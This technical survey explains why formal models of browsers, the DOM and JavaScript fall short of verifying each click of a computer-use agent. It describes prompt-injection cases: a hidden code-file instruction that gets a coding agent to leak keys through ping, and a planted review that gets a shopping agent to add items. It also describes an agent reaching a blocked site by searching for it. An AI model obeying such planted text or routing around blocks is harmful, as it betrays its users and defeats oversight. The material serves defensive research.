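# Why web browsers and graphical interfaces lack usable formal models for computer-use agents

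## What verifying an agent's click would require

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. Agents that work inside a web browser, such as OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, are called browser agents. They shop, fill in forms and handle email from accounts that their users have logged in to, so a wrong click can spend money or delete data. One way to prevent this would be to prove, before each click, that the click cannot break a given rule. Engineers already write such proofs for some software, using a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a system's states and of how each action changes them. Researchers have built formal models for parts of the browser, such as WebSpec for browser security mechanisms, but none covers every step from a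 click to its effect.

### The agent, the browser and the order button

A browser agent consists of a large language model and a runtime, the program that connects the model to the browser. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two work in a loop. The runtime captures the state of the current tab and passes it to the model. The model picks the next action from a predefined set, such as click, scroll or go to an address, and supplies the details the action needs. The runtime carries out the action and captures the state again, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. Depending on the agent, the captured state may be a screenshot, the page's underlying structure, or the accessibility tree, the structured description of interface elements that software exposes to screen readers. A click may therefore specify screen coordinates or a numbered element.

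Browsers send requests to servers, and servers reply, using a protocol called HTTP. A server sends a page's content and structure in a text format called HTML. The browser turns the HTML into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree of objects through which scripts written in JavaScript read and change the page.

Now suppose that an agent has filled a basket in an online shop and is about to click "Place order". The user's rule is that the total may be at most $50. (Meng and colleagues use nearly the same rule, for a checkout on Amazon.) Several things happen between the click and the charge on the user's card:

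1. The browser works out which element lies at the clicked position.
2. It creates a click event and delivers it to the event handlers, the functions that the page has registered for such an event.
3. The handlers run as JavaScript and may read or rewrite the DOM.
4. The browser or a script assembles the order, often from a form, into an HTTP request.
5. The browser applies its security policy to the request and sends it, usually with cookies that identify the logged-in user.
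6. The shop's server computes the final price, charges the card and records the order.

### The check, stated formally

The simplest suitable model is a transition system. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions and a transition relation T, which is a set of triples (s, a, s′). A triple belongs to T when action a, taken in state s, can lead to state s′. The same s and a may appear with several different successors s′, which is how a model expresses uncertainty about an outcome without putting probabilities on it. Write φ for the rule, as a condition that each state either meets or fails. Then:

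*Action a is allowed in state s if and only if φ(s′) holds for every s′ such that (s, a, s′) is in T.*

For the order button, s includes the basket, the delivery address, the page and the shop's records; a is the click; and φ is the condition that the agent has placed no order above $50. If φ holds at the start and the agent takes only allowed actions, φ holds in every state the agent can reach, which makes it an invariant. However, pages and servers also change without the agent acting, such as when a timer fires or the shop updates a price, so T must include those changes and φ must still hold after them.

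Because the condition must hold "for every" successor in T, leaving out a possible outcome can make the check easier to pass, and with no successors it passes trivially. Suppose the model's only successor for the click is an order at the $47 shown on the screen, but the shop adds $6 for shipping at the last moment. The check passes and the shop charges $53. The proof is valid, but the model omitted the outcome that occurred.

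A sound model rules this out, because it allows every transition the real system can make. More precisely, each real state x is linked to the model states that describe it, and the model is sound if, whenever s describes x and the real system can move from x to x′ under action a, T contains a triple (s, a, s′) in which s′ describes x′. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a more general version of this condition that also handles probabilities.

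A sound model can be vague. It might put the final total anywhere between the displayed price and that price plus the highest possible shipping and tax. If the extras can reach $8, a $47 basket could cost up to $55, and the check refuses the order even if the real total would have been $49. A model in which any click may do anything is also sound, but it forbids every click. It is hard to build a sound model that is precise enough to let ordinary actions through. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts some loss of this kind. One example it gives is a conservative test for whether a virus can enter human cells, which would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

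The check also takes the current state s as given, but the agent has only an observation o, such as a screenshot. Two checkout pages can show the same button and the same $47 price but have different handlers behind the button and different prices on the server. The check must therefore cover C(o), the set of all states consistent with o, and require every successor of every state in C(o) to satisfy φ. When the agent can see less, C(o) is larger and the check rejects more clicks. The page may also change between the runtime's capture and the click, which enlarges the set further. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of work on models that predict the consequences of actions, finds that errors in observation and state can carry through into unsafe decisions, and therefore rejects predictive accuracy as sufficient evidence of safety.

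Finally, the model must contain the things that the rule is about. The $50 rule mentions an order and its total, and a model whose states are grids of pixels contains neither. The difference between the level at which someone states a rule ("spend at most $50") and the level at which a program checks it ("click at these coordinates") is called the semantic gap. Meng and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets an agent click only at (246, 1023), which makes no sense because what lies at that point depends on the site, its state and the screen resolution. They also tried a cruder rule that stopped an agent from navigating directly to the site Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. They judge it infeasible to list and block every sequence of actions that leads to the same place, and ceLLMate, the system they built, checks network requests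 instead of clicks.

### Why a file system is easier

Operating systems offer a much better defined boundary for checking a program's actions. To change a file, a program normally has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The list of calls is fixed, each has defined arguments, and the kernel receives the request before anything happens to the file. A rule such as "this program may write only in its own folder" can therefore be checked by testing the file path in a handful of calls. A click has no comparable fixed meaning. Meng and colleagues point out that the same click may open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands.

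*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, identifies two conditions behind traditional enforceable guarantees. The policy is written in a formal language, in which every statement has an exact meaning, and it usually refers to a fixed list of possible actions, such as system calls. The paper also stresses complete mediation, the principle that every request must be checked. Agents make all of this harder because they turn a broad instruction directly into low-level actions, with no layers in between where a rule could be applied.

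Proofs about real systems are possible where the boundary is good. The standard example is seL4, a formally verified microkernel (a minimal operating-system kernel). *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, reports that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

A clean boundary, however, helps only with rules that belong at its level. A kernel can control which files a browser writes, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the browser, one layer up, determines which cookies go to which website. The $50 limit is even harder for the kernel to enforce, since the browser normally encrypts the order before the kernel handles it. Even a named command can have effects that the person writing a rule overlooks. The same paper gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's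 coding agent, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but not for the network tool ping. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code file to make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that ping performs.

### What "usable" adds

Besides meeting the conditions so far, a useful model has to cover the many different sites people use, not just one demonstration shop. It also has to give a result within the few seconds an agent takes for each step, or users will switch the check off.

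Speed may be a smaller problem than upkeep. Finding a proof can take very long, but many kinds of proof are quick to check once finished, and Ammann's programme relies on that difference. Someone could prove the difficult facts about a shop's checkout page in advance and leave only a small test for the moment of the click. But shops change their scripts, layouts and prices without notice, and a proof about one version of the checkout script does not cover the next. Each change may require new modelling and a new proof, and Ammann acknowledges that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. A browser is much larger than a microkernel, and the order passes through other systems besides the browser.

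### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

The best-known general proposal for checks like this one is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out in May 2024. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI can remain a black box. In the shop, T is the world model, φ is the specification, and the verifier is whatever program evaluates "for every s′".

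Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want. The $50 limit needs only level 3, a hand-written rule about one limited property, so nearly all the difficulty in this example lies in building the world model. Engineers have built adequate world models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as with aircraft controllers. For systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this may not be possible. They suggest having AI systems write the models, ideally in a form that experts can audit. They also suggest representing an unpredictable party, which here could be a shop's server, by a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

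They consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, and answer in part that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a web task of 50 clicks, this lower bound is about 0.61 if ε is 1 percent and about 0.95 if ε is 0.1 percent. Most people would not consider either figure a guarantee that their bank card is safe. The figures also assume that ε holds for the pages the agent meets, but an attacker who controls part of a page can try to steer the agent into the states where the model is wrong.

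Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Ammann responds to the critics that a sound model needs to be accurate but not exact, and that a monitor can watch for departures from the model and hand control to a more cautious backup. A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop behind the original paper, called the claim that sound and non-trivial approximations are feasible "risible".

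Ammann says the approach suits domains with a solid scientific understanding, but concedes that safe chatbots are a poor target because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety in it. A web shop falls in between. It is far easier to model than a virus in one respect, because software follows exact instructions. But the instructions that set the final price run on a server that the agent's user cannot inspect, and the page around the button is full of product descriptions and reviews in ordinary language, which the agent reads and may act on. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strongest for the server, where the user has the least evidence that any model is right.

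The largest practical test of these ideas, *Safeguarded AI*, has since shifted to easier problems. It is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a revised plan, saying that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second round of applications that join software to physical processes, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity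 projects, whose targets include containing AI agents.

ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software components and to provide machine-checked proofs of their main properties, under stated assumptions about the attacker. A team that writes a component has all of its code and can fix its interface before the proof begins, whereas a browser agent has to act on code that strangers wrote and can change at any time. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents in such changing environments learn formally analyzable world models and refine them as they act. The paper cites early results for separate parts of this proposal, such as learned models with a measurable error, and presents the whole as a vision.

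## Formal models of browser security policy

A browser often has pages open from sites that have no reason to trust each other, such as a bank and an unknown blog. Its security policy is the set of rules that isolates such sites from each other. The central rule, the same-origin policy, limits what a page from one origin may do to a page from another, where an origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Other rules determine which requests carry which cookies. A site can also send a Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that lists, among other things, where its page may load scripts from. When an agent clicks "Place order", these rules matter most at the fifth of the six steps between the click and the charge, where the browser determines whether to send the request and which cookies to attach.

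Since 2010, several groups have formally modelled browser security rules to find out whether cookies, origins and content policies keep sites apart no matter what the sites do. They considered any possible behaviour because an attacker can write a site that does anything the browser permits. Checking an agent's click instead requires knowing what one particular site will do next.

### Three attackers and a bounded search

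In 2010, Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, in *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security*, presented the first formal model of the web as a whole. It represents browsers, servers, scripts, HTTP and the domain name system. It groups all scripts from one origin into a single "script context", since the browser does not protect them from each other. The model comes with three attackers:

- A web attacker runs at least one site, with its own domain names and valid certificates, and the user visits it. The attacker's page can then make the user's browser send requests to other sites with the user's cookies attached.
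- An active network attacker can also read, block and forge unencrypted traffic.
- A gadget attacker is a web attacker who can also place limited content, such as a link in a comment, on an honest site.

The assumption that the user visits the attacker's site is reasonable because an attacker can get visitors cheaply. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers bought more than 50,000 advertising impressions for $30.

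Akhawe and colleagues test for two security goals. The first is that a new browser feature must preserve the invariants that existing sites rely on, such as the rule that a browser will not send a DELETE request to another origin without that origin's permission. The second is session integrity, which means that an attacker cannot cause an honest server to take a sensitive action such as transferring money. To test session integrity, the model records the cause of every request, which may be a script's call or a redirect from another server, and checks whether the attacker appears anywhere in the chain of causes.

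The team wrote the core of the model in about 2,000 lines of Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches for counterexamples. They then added five web security mechanisms, each in 20 to 214 more lines, and found a flaw in every one, two already known and three new. One of the new flaws was in a draft of HTML5 that let forms send PUT and DELETE requests, but only to the form's own origin. The team used Alloy to find that an attacker's page could send a PUT request to the attacker's server, which could redirect it to an honest server that did not expect one. Hundreds of experts had reviewed HTML5 without noticing this, and its working group adopted the proposed fix.

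Another of the new flaws was in a defence that an earlier researcher had proposed and, using Alloy, had concluded was secure. Sites would inspect the Referer header, which names the page a request came from. The researcher's model left out redirects, so the conclusion was unsound. Akhawe and colleagues included redirects in their model and found an attack that used one.

Alloy checks only cases with up to a chosen number of objects of each type, which was 8 in these experiments. After the team fixed the HTML5 flaw in the model, larger searches ran out of memory. A search that finds no flaws therefore rules out only small counterexamples.

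### Models that run particular scripts

Akhawe and colleagues modeled only the requests a script can cause, not what it computes. *Featherweight Firefox* (Bohannon and Pierce, 2010) instead defines a small language resembling JavaScript and specifies every step of its execution in a small-step semantics. The model is an OCaml program of about 2,500 lines. Its state consists of windows, pages, document nodes, the variables of running scripts, cookies and open network connections. The modeled browser waits for an input, runs any scripts the input triggers, emits outputs such as network requests, and then waits again.

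One input in Bohannon and Pierce's browser model, click_button, is close to what is needed to check an agent's actions. It identifies a button by its window and its position in the page's sequence of buttons. When the input arrives, the browser queues one task for each handler on that button and runs them all before it accepts another input. But Bohannon and Pierce left out forms, frames, redirects and the difference between GET and POST requests. They also deliberately avoided modelling a two-dimensional display, so nothing in the model connects screen coordinates to a button. They included no security rules because they intended the model as a "blank slate" on which others could try out policies.

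According to the survey of earlier models in *WebSpec* (Veronese, Farinier and colleagues, 2022), Bohannon's 2012 thesis contains a version of the model for Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Another group extended this version to formalize what the cookie attributes Secure and HttpOnly guarantee against attackers.

Other researchers modelled the web to verify protocols, such as those for logging in to one site with an account from another. WebSpi, by Bansal and colleagues, is a library of basic browser and server components for ProVerif, an automatic protocol verifier. A developer adds a site or protocol and uses ProVerif to check its security properties. Veronese and colleagues call WebSpi's browser model "rather primitive", but adequate for this purpose because a protocol uses only a few browser features.

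The Web Infrastructure Model is much larger. Veronese and colleagues described it in 2022 as the most comprehensive and best maintained model of the web. It exists on paper rather than as a program, so people have to write and check its proofs by hand. Researchers have used it to analyse the login and authorization standards OAuth 2.0 (2016) and OpenID Connect (2017), a stricter profile for financial services (2019), and the Web Payment APIs, which let a site request a payment through the browser (2022).

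These protocol analyses can describe exactly what certain scripts and servers do because a standard specifies how the honest parties behave. This detail makes the payment analysis more relevant to the $50 order than most work in this field. However, someone would still have to work out how each shop calculates shipping and what its order button runs, since no standard specifies either.

### A browser with a verified kernel

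A proof about a model does not rule out mistakes in the browser's code. The designers of OP, a research browser from 2008, split it into separate components around a small kernel. They used the tool Maude to check a model of that kernel against the same-origin policy, but the kernel that users ran was a different program. Jang, Tatlock and Lerner avoided this problem in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (2012) by writing the kernel of their browser, Quark, in Coq and proving theorems about that code.

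Proving a whole browser correct would have been far too expensive. The seL4 microkernel had taken more than 13 person-years, as Jang and colleagues point out. They instead proved properties of a kernel of a few hundred lines and put everything else in sandboxes that can communicate only with the kernel. The sandboxed code includes WebKit, the open-source engine behind Safari, and comes to about a million lines. Quark could still run sites as complex as Gmail and Facebook. The team proved five theorems, all of which hold even if an attacker has taken complete control of a tab:

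1. Only the user's control keys, and not data from the web, can influence how the kernel responds to a given request.
2. No tab can affect how the kernel responds to another tab.
3. No tab can open a direct connection to a server outside its own domain.
4. No tab can read or store another domain's cookies.
5. The bar at the top always shows the current tab's domain.

Jang and colleagues state such theorems by describing the kernel's behaviour as a trace, a list of the system calls it has made, and specifying the correct response to each request. For example, if a tab for google.com requests a connection to mail.google.com, the kernel must open it, but if the tab requests one to an unrelated host, the kernel must return an error.

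When the user clicks the mouse, the kernel looks up the pointer's coordinates and forwards them to the current tab. WebKit, which the proofs do not cover, then determines which element is there and which handlers to run. If a handler sends an order to the shop's server, the kernel allows the connection because the domains match. An attacker who controlled the shop's tab could therefore order anything the shop sells without violating any of the five theorems.

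### How WebSpec describes a browser

Of these models, WebSpec describes browser-side security mechanisms in the most detail. Veronese and colleagues wrote it in Coq and added a compiler that translates queries about the model for Z3, an automated theorem prover. This lets them search for flaws automatically, as with Alloy, and also write proofs that cover cases of any size.

A State in WebSpec has six fields: the window with its document and any frames inside it, a record of network requests and responses, the cookies, a service worker (a script that can intercept a site's requests), a store for temporary files and the site's local storage. An Event is a single change to that state, such as sending a request, receiving a response, updating the DOM or setting a cookie from a script. The Global environment contains whatever stays constant during a run, including the browser's configuration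 and the set of available pages. The solver can choose those pages freely, so a search is not limited to sites that someone has described in advance.

The relation *Reachable gb evs st* holds when the browser, starting from its initial state in environment gb, can reach state st by going through the events evs one after another. Every WebSpec invariant has the form "if a state is reachable and some hypothesis is true, then some conclusion is true."

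A simple example is the rule that only a secure connection can set a cookie marked Secure through a response header. In WebSpec it covers every environment, event list, state, response and cookie, and reads as follows:

1. *Reachable gb evs st*: the browser can actually get into this state.
2. The latest event in evs is the arrival of a response.
3. That response has a header that sets a cookie.
4. The cookie has the Secure attribute.
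5. Then the address of the response uses HTTPS.

The first four lines are the conditions and the fifth is the conclusion. To check for a flaw, Veronese and colleagues negate the conclusion and use Z3 to look for a run that satisfies all five lines. One part of Z3 tries to prove that no such run exists, while another part searches longer and longer sequences of events in parallel. For the Secure cookie rule, the proof succeeded within two minutes, by which time the search had reached 50 events without finding such a run. Because neither Z3 nor the compiler has been verified, the team also proved the rule directly in Coq.

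### The ten invariants and what broke them

The table gives all ten invariants in simplified form, with their status in 2022. A preflight is a preliminary request in which a browser asks a server for permission. Trusted Types is a browser feature that stops scripts from inserting unchecked text into a page as HTML.

| Invariant | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Only a secure connection can set a Secure cookie through a header | Holds |
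| Scripts cannot read HttpOnly cookies | Holds |
| Only a domain and scripts in its own pages can set its \_\_Host- cookies | Fails (new attack) |
| Only scripts that a page's CSP allows can read or change its DOM | Fails (known flaw) |
| The browser enforces the CSP that the server sent | Fails (known flaw) |
| If a page forbids all Trusted Types, no script can insert HTML through the protected functions | Fails (known flaw) |
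| A document from a local address, such as a data: URL, inherits the CSP of the page that started the navigation | Holds, but a planned change would break it (new finding) |
| The Origin header names the origin that really made the request | Holds |
| A cross-origin request of a non-simple kind needs a preflight | Holds |
| Permission for such a request comes from the destination itself | Holds |

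The new attack on \_\_Host- cookies combines two features that work as intended separately. A cookie whose name begins with \_\_Host- is supposed to belong to one host only, so that a neighbouring subdomain cannot tamper with it. The old document.domain feature lets pages on two subdomains of the same parent access each other if both opt in. In the attack, a page on one subdomain contains a frame from another, and a script in each sets document.domain to their common parent. The framed script can then set a cookie through the outer page. When the browser checks the cookie's name, it uses the outer page's original address, so it accepts a \_\_Host- cookie written by a script on a different host. The attack trace has 15 events. The invariant holds in the model when document.domain is disabled, which Google had already announced Chrome would do by default.

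Veronese and colleagues also configured the model to match older versions of the web platform and rediscovered five published attacks. For four of the flaws in the current platform, they proposed fixes and proved them correct in Coq. The longest of these proofs is 348 lines, and the shortest they report, for the Trusted Types fix, is 54.

Finding the flaws took a lot of computing time because the search time grows exponentially with the length of the trace. The 15-event attack took 58 days to find on a machine with 32 virtual processors. The team shortened the searches with lemmas, which are proven statements that a certain starting situation is reachable, such as an attacker's script already running in a page. Z3 can then begin from that situation instead of constructing it event by event. With a lemma, the search for the \_\_Host- attack took 23 minutes, but the team had extracted this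 lemma from the trace of an earlier run, so the figure shows roughly how quickly they could retest the browser after a fix, rather than how long a first discovery takes. General lemmas written in advance also shortened the searches. Z3 had not found one 17-event attack after 60 days without them, but found it in about six hours with them.

Even searches this slow would not delay an agent. The invariants apply to all sites, so a browser maker could run the searches whenever the platform changes rather than each time an agent clicks.

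It is less clear how faithfully the model describes real browsers. Veronese and colleagues translate each attack into an executable test, and they used Chrome and Firefox to confirm all five problems with the current platform and its planned change. For every component of the model, they also had Z3 produce a state that uses it and checked that real browsers can reach the same state. These tests show that browsers can do some of what the model allows, but not that the model allows everything browsers can do, which soundness requires. The researchers acknowledge that their tests are empirical evidence and not a proof of correctness.

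### Checking recordings of real browsers

In 2024, several of the same researchers tried doing without a browser model. In *Web Platform Threats*, Bernardo, Veronese and colleagues argue that such models are extremely hard to maintain because browser makers keep adding and changing security mechanisms. They also note that many security bugs come from mistakes in browser code, even when the specification is correct. Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, has roughly 35 million lines of code.

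They therefore kept the invariants and applied them to recordings of browser activity. The Web Platform Tests are a shared suite that browser makers use to check that their products follow the standards. Bernardo and colleagues ran 24,896 of these tests in each of Chromium, Firefox and Safari, and recorded events such as network requests, changes to stored cookies and scripts reading cookies. They then used Z3 to check the resulting 74,688 traces against nine invariants, three of them from WebSpec.

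They found violations in 104 tests and traced them to ten attacks and five kinds of false alarm. In one attack, a secure page in Safari could send unencrypted requests if an insecure page displayed it in a frame, so someone on the network could read or alter the data. Apple fixed this in Safari 16.6.

Checking a trace took 19 to 32 seconds on average, depending on the browser, and more than 3,000 checks ended without an answer. The method also misses anything the tests do not exercise. No test in the suite combined document.domain with a \_\_Host- cookie, so the recordings contained no sign of the new attack found with WebSpec. The researchers wrote additional tests for such combinations. The larger drawback for an agent is that a recording can reveal an order above $50 only after the agent has placed it.

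### Why buying and cancelling look the same

WebSpec lets a script make any of the supported browser calls, in any order and with any data available to it, instead of modeling the script's text. The script can change the page, set a cookie, send a request or load a new address in a frame. Veronese and colleagues explain that they "are not interested in application-specific behavior".

Modeling scripts as arbitrary sequences of permitted browser calls is the right choice for questions about the platform. A script can produce only sequences that the browser permits, so a rule that holds for all permitted sequences holds for every script, including those an attacker has yet to write. A shop can rewrite its checkout page every day without anyone having to redo the proof. This choice also keeps the searches manageable. Veronese and colleagues say that exact script semantics, as in Featherweight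 Firefox, hinder automatic verification because the solver then has to deal with whole JavaScript programs.

The same choice makes the model useless for the $50 rule. Suppose the shop's page has one button to place an order and another to cancel it. Each button's handler sends a POST request to the shop's own origin, with the same cookie identifying the user. The two requests differ only in their path or contents. WebSpec represents a request's contents as a number or as nothing, and it has no server that could interpret the number as an order. None of the ten invariants distinguishes the two requests. The browser's policy permits both, as it should, because customers need to do both.

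Adding the shop's order records to the model and defining a certain number to mean "order for $53" would not fix this. A script in WebSpec can send any permitted request at any time, so the shop's page could place a $53 order after any click, or without one. The $50 check would then reject every action on the page, including waiting.

To let the $47 order through, someone would have to replace A with B(p) for the script the shop actually uses. This requires an exact account of JavaScript and the DOM and a description of the shop's server. Veronese and colleagues faced the same limit and left out the Web Payment APIs, because a meaningful treatment would have required detailed models of payment providers and merchants' servers.

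### What isolation adds to an agent check

Isolation guarantees would still make the checkout page much easier to model. Without them, the model would have to include every other page open in the browser, since any of them might rewrite the order form just before the click. If the same-origin policy holds, scripts from other origins cannot change the shop's page directly, so the modeller can leave out transitions in which they do. Similarly, if a \_\_Host- cookie identifies the user's account, its integrity means that a page on a neighbouring subdomain cannot swap it for one that identifies a different account. WebSpec's attack shows why such a rule needs checking before anyone relies on it.

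The modeller cannot leave out third-party scripts or requests from other sites. An advertising or analytics script that the shop loads from another company runs with the shop's own origin and can do whatever the shop's scripts can do. Other sites can also make the browser send certain requests to the shop without touching its page. The SameSite cookie attribute is meant to keep the user's cookies out of such requests, but Bernardo and colleagues found ways around it in current browsers.

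An agent can also carry information and instructions between sites. Akhawe and colleagues assume that the user is "not confused", meaning they read the address bar correctly and do not mistake the attacker's site for an honest one. This assumption is much riskier for an agent because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions for the agent in content it reads. Suppose a gadget attacker posts a product review containing an instruction for agents to add a second item to the basket, and the agent follows it. The resulting request comes from the shop's page, through the shop's script, after an ordinary click. The attacker's server is not in the chain of causes, so session integrity, as Akhawe and colleagues define it, still holds.

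An agent can also read a delivery address on a site in one tab and type it into a form on a different site in another, and the browser treats the typing as the user's own. Akhawe and colleagues note that one could relax their assumption about the user to study deceptive content. For an agent, the relaxed model would have to let text from any site the agent has read affect its actions on every other site, an influence the same-origin policy does not restrict.

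## Formal models of the page tree and of JavaScript

To predict what the "Place order" button does, a checker needs a model of the shop's script. The button's handler may read the total from the page, fill in a hidden field or assemble the order itself. Modelling this requires formal accounts of JavaScript and of the DOM, the page's tree of objects. Researchers have built detailed models of both, and the best JavaScript model can now be updated almost automatically when the official standard changes. Even together, these models would not predict the order, because the script also depends on browser functions and server replies that neither includes.

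### The page as a heap of objects

*A Formal Semantics of the Core DOM in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Herzberg, 2018) formalizes the page tree and the main operations on it in the proof assistant Isabelle, following the official DOM standard as it stood in March 2017.

The Core DOM model stores a page in a heap, which maps pointers to objects. Each pointer has a type, such as element, text or document. An element object holds a tag name, a list of pointers to its children and a set of named attributes. If a checkout page has a paragraph reading "Total: $47", the heap contains an element with the tag name "p" and one child pointer, which leads to a text object containing that text. Each document also has a list of nodes that exist in memory but are not in the visible page, such as a warning message that a script has created but not yet inserted.

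Every operation has the same general type:

*heap → exception + (result × heap)*

An operation takes a heap and arguments, and returns either an error or a result with a new heap. The outcome depends only on these inputs, so for this part of the page the transition relation T needs only one successor per operation, without the uncertainty that a server adds.

One operation, adopt_node, moves a node to a new document. It removes the node from its parent's list of children or, if the node has no parent, from the old document's list of unplaced nodes. It then adds the node to the new document's list of unplaced nodes. Another operation, insert_before, calls adopt_node and then puts the node into its new place in the tree.

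Brucker and Herzberg call a heap well-formed if it meets seven conditions. For example, no node may be its own ancestor, no node may have two parents, and no list of children may contain the same node twice. They proved that each of the nine operations they examined preserves all seven conditions. Any sequence of these operations that starts with a well-formed heap and runs without an error therefore leaves the heap well-formed.

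The condition about duplicates illustrates such a proof. If a script inserts a node under an element that is already its parent, the node might appear twice in the list of children, and removing it once would leave a copy behind. The standard does not address this case. To rule out duplicates, Brucker and Herzberg proved that after adopt_node, every list of children is still free of duplicates and none contains the moved node. The insertion then adds the node to one list, once, so no duplicate can arise.

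They also proved which parts of the heap some operations can change. Setting an attribute, for instance, changes only that element's attributes. If a handler does nothing but set an attribute that disables the order button, a checker could conclude that the text of the total stays the same.

### Running the official tests on the model

A proof about the Core DOM applies to real pages only if the model matches the standard. In *Formalizing (Web) Standards*, Brucker and Herzberg (2018) tested this by translating some of the official Web Platform Tests into Isabelle and running them on the model. One test creates three elements a, b and c and tries to insert b into a, before c. Since c is not a child of a, the operation must fail with a "NotFoundError".

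They then generalized this test from three particular elements to a theorem about all elements. The theorem needed assumptions that are not in the test. For example, the inserted node must not be an ancestor of its new parent, because inserting an ancestor causes a different error.

*Formal Foundations for Provably Safe Web Components* (Herzberg, 2019) describes the testing more fully. The official suite had more than 30,000 test files, including 262 for the DOM and 123 for the shadow DOM, a later addition. Herzberg classed 49 of the 262 DOM files as relevant and translated the parts that the model could express. The model passed all the translated tests. The other DOM files test features that the model lacks, such as events, or details of JavaScript's types.

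These results are good evidence for the operations the tests exercise, but coverage is uneven. Brucker and Herzberg found that only 5 of the 26 test cases for insertBefore applied to their model, and none for setAttribute did. Confidence in the model of setAttribute therefore depends on people having read the standard correctly.

The model is also slow because it was built for proofs. On a laptop, one test of finding an element by its identifier took 2.8 seconds with the faster of two methods and 467 seconds with the more trustworthy one. An agent with a few seconds for each step would need a faster implementation.

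### Shadow trees and shared pages

A shop's page often includes parts that other companies wrote, such as a review widget. The checkout would be much easier to model if the widget could not access the order form. Shadow trees, which developers use to build reusable components, offer some of this separation. A shadow tree is a subtree attached to an element so that ordinary searches of the page skip it.

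Brucker and Herzberg's *Shadow DOM* extended the Core DOM with shadow trees without redoing the earlier proofs. Herzberg then defined what it means for DOM operations to respect the boundary between components, and proved that many do not. Operations that involve a node's owner document are a particular problem because the components on a page share that document. Herzberg proposed giving each shadow tree some features of a document, including its own list of unplaced nodes, and proved that this would make many operations safer.

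That proposal would change the standard, but a modeller has to work with existing pages. The latest version of the proofs, Brucker and Herzberg's *A Formalization of Web Components* (2026), still describes the DOM standard as specifying no safety properties for components. Herzberg also describes ShadowCrypt, a tool meant to protect what users type by putting input fields in shadow trees. Other researchers bypassed it, for example by using less common input fields that it did not cover.

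### Proofs about scripts that change the page

The Core DOM proofs concern the operations themselves. Other research aims to prove what a particular script does when it calls them. *Local Hoare Reasoning about DOM* (Gardner, Smith and colleagues, 2008) took a first step with a small fragment of the DOM that contains the tree structure and simple text.

Such proofs use statements of the form {P} C {Q}, which mean that if condition P holds before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. On a page with thousands of nodes, a script may change only two, and restating the condition of all the others would be tedious. Separation logic avoids this with the operator ∗. The formula P ∗ Q means that the heap splits into two parts that do not overlap, one satisfying P and the other Q. A proof about a script then only has to describe the part of the heap that the script uses, because a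 general rule guarantees that the rest stays unchanged.

In *DOM*, Raad, Fragoso Santos and Gardner (2016) applied this method to a larger fragment of the standard, with four of its twelve node types: documents, elements, text and attributes. Their rules for reading an attribute mention only that attribute and its element. The 2008 approach required separate specifications depending on which elements contained which others. For a short program that reads an attribute from two elements and writes to a third, it needed at least six specifications, compared with one in *DOM*.

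They then verified several ad blockers written in JavaScript. The core function of these blockers looks up an image's address in a remote database of blocked addresses, or in a local cache, and replaces the address if it is on the list. This is close to what is needed for the order button, because someone could use the same method to prove that a shop's handler never alters the displayed total. But a person has to state what each script should do and construct the proof. The fragment also excludes events, which Raad and colleagues left for future work.

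### What the tree models leave out

A real checkout page also has buttons that submit forms, a visual layout and a connection to a server. The table shows how the Core DOM and its extensions treat these features.

| Feature | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of HTML elements | Every element has a tag name, children and attributes. A button differs from a paragraph only in its name. |
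| Forms | A form is an ordinary element. No operation collects its fields or submits it. |
| Events | None. Herzberg excluded tests that involve them. |
| Styling and layout | A style is text in an attribute. No element has a size or position. |
| Navigation | No operation loads a new address. Brucker and Herzberg left frames, which show one page inside another, to future work. |
| Network | Operations return an error or a new heap, and nothing else. They cannot send a request. |

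A checker using this model could verify that the page is still a proper tree after the handler has run, but not that the handler placed an order. The fragment that Raad and colleagues formalized has a similar limit because it consists of operations for creating, reading and updating documents.

### Hand-written models of JavaScript

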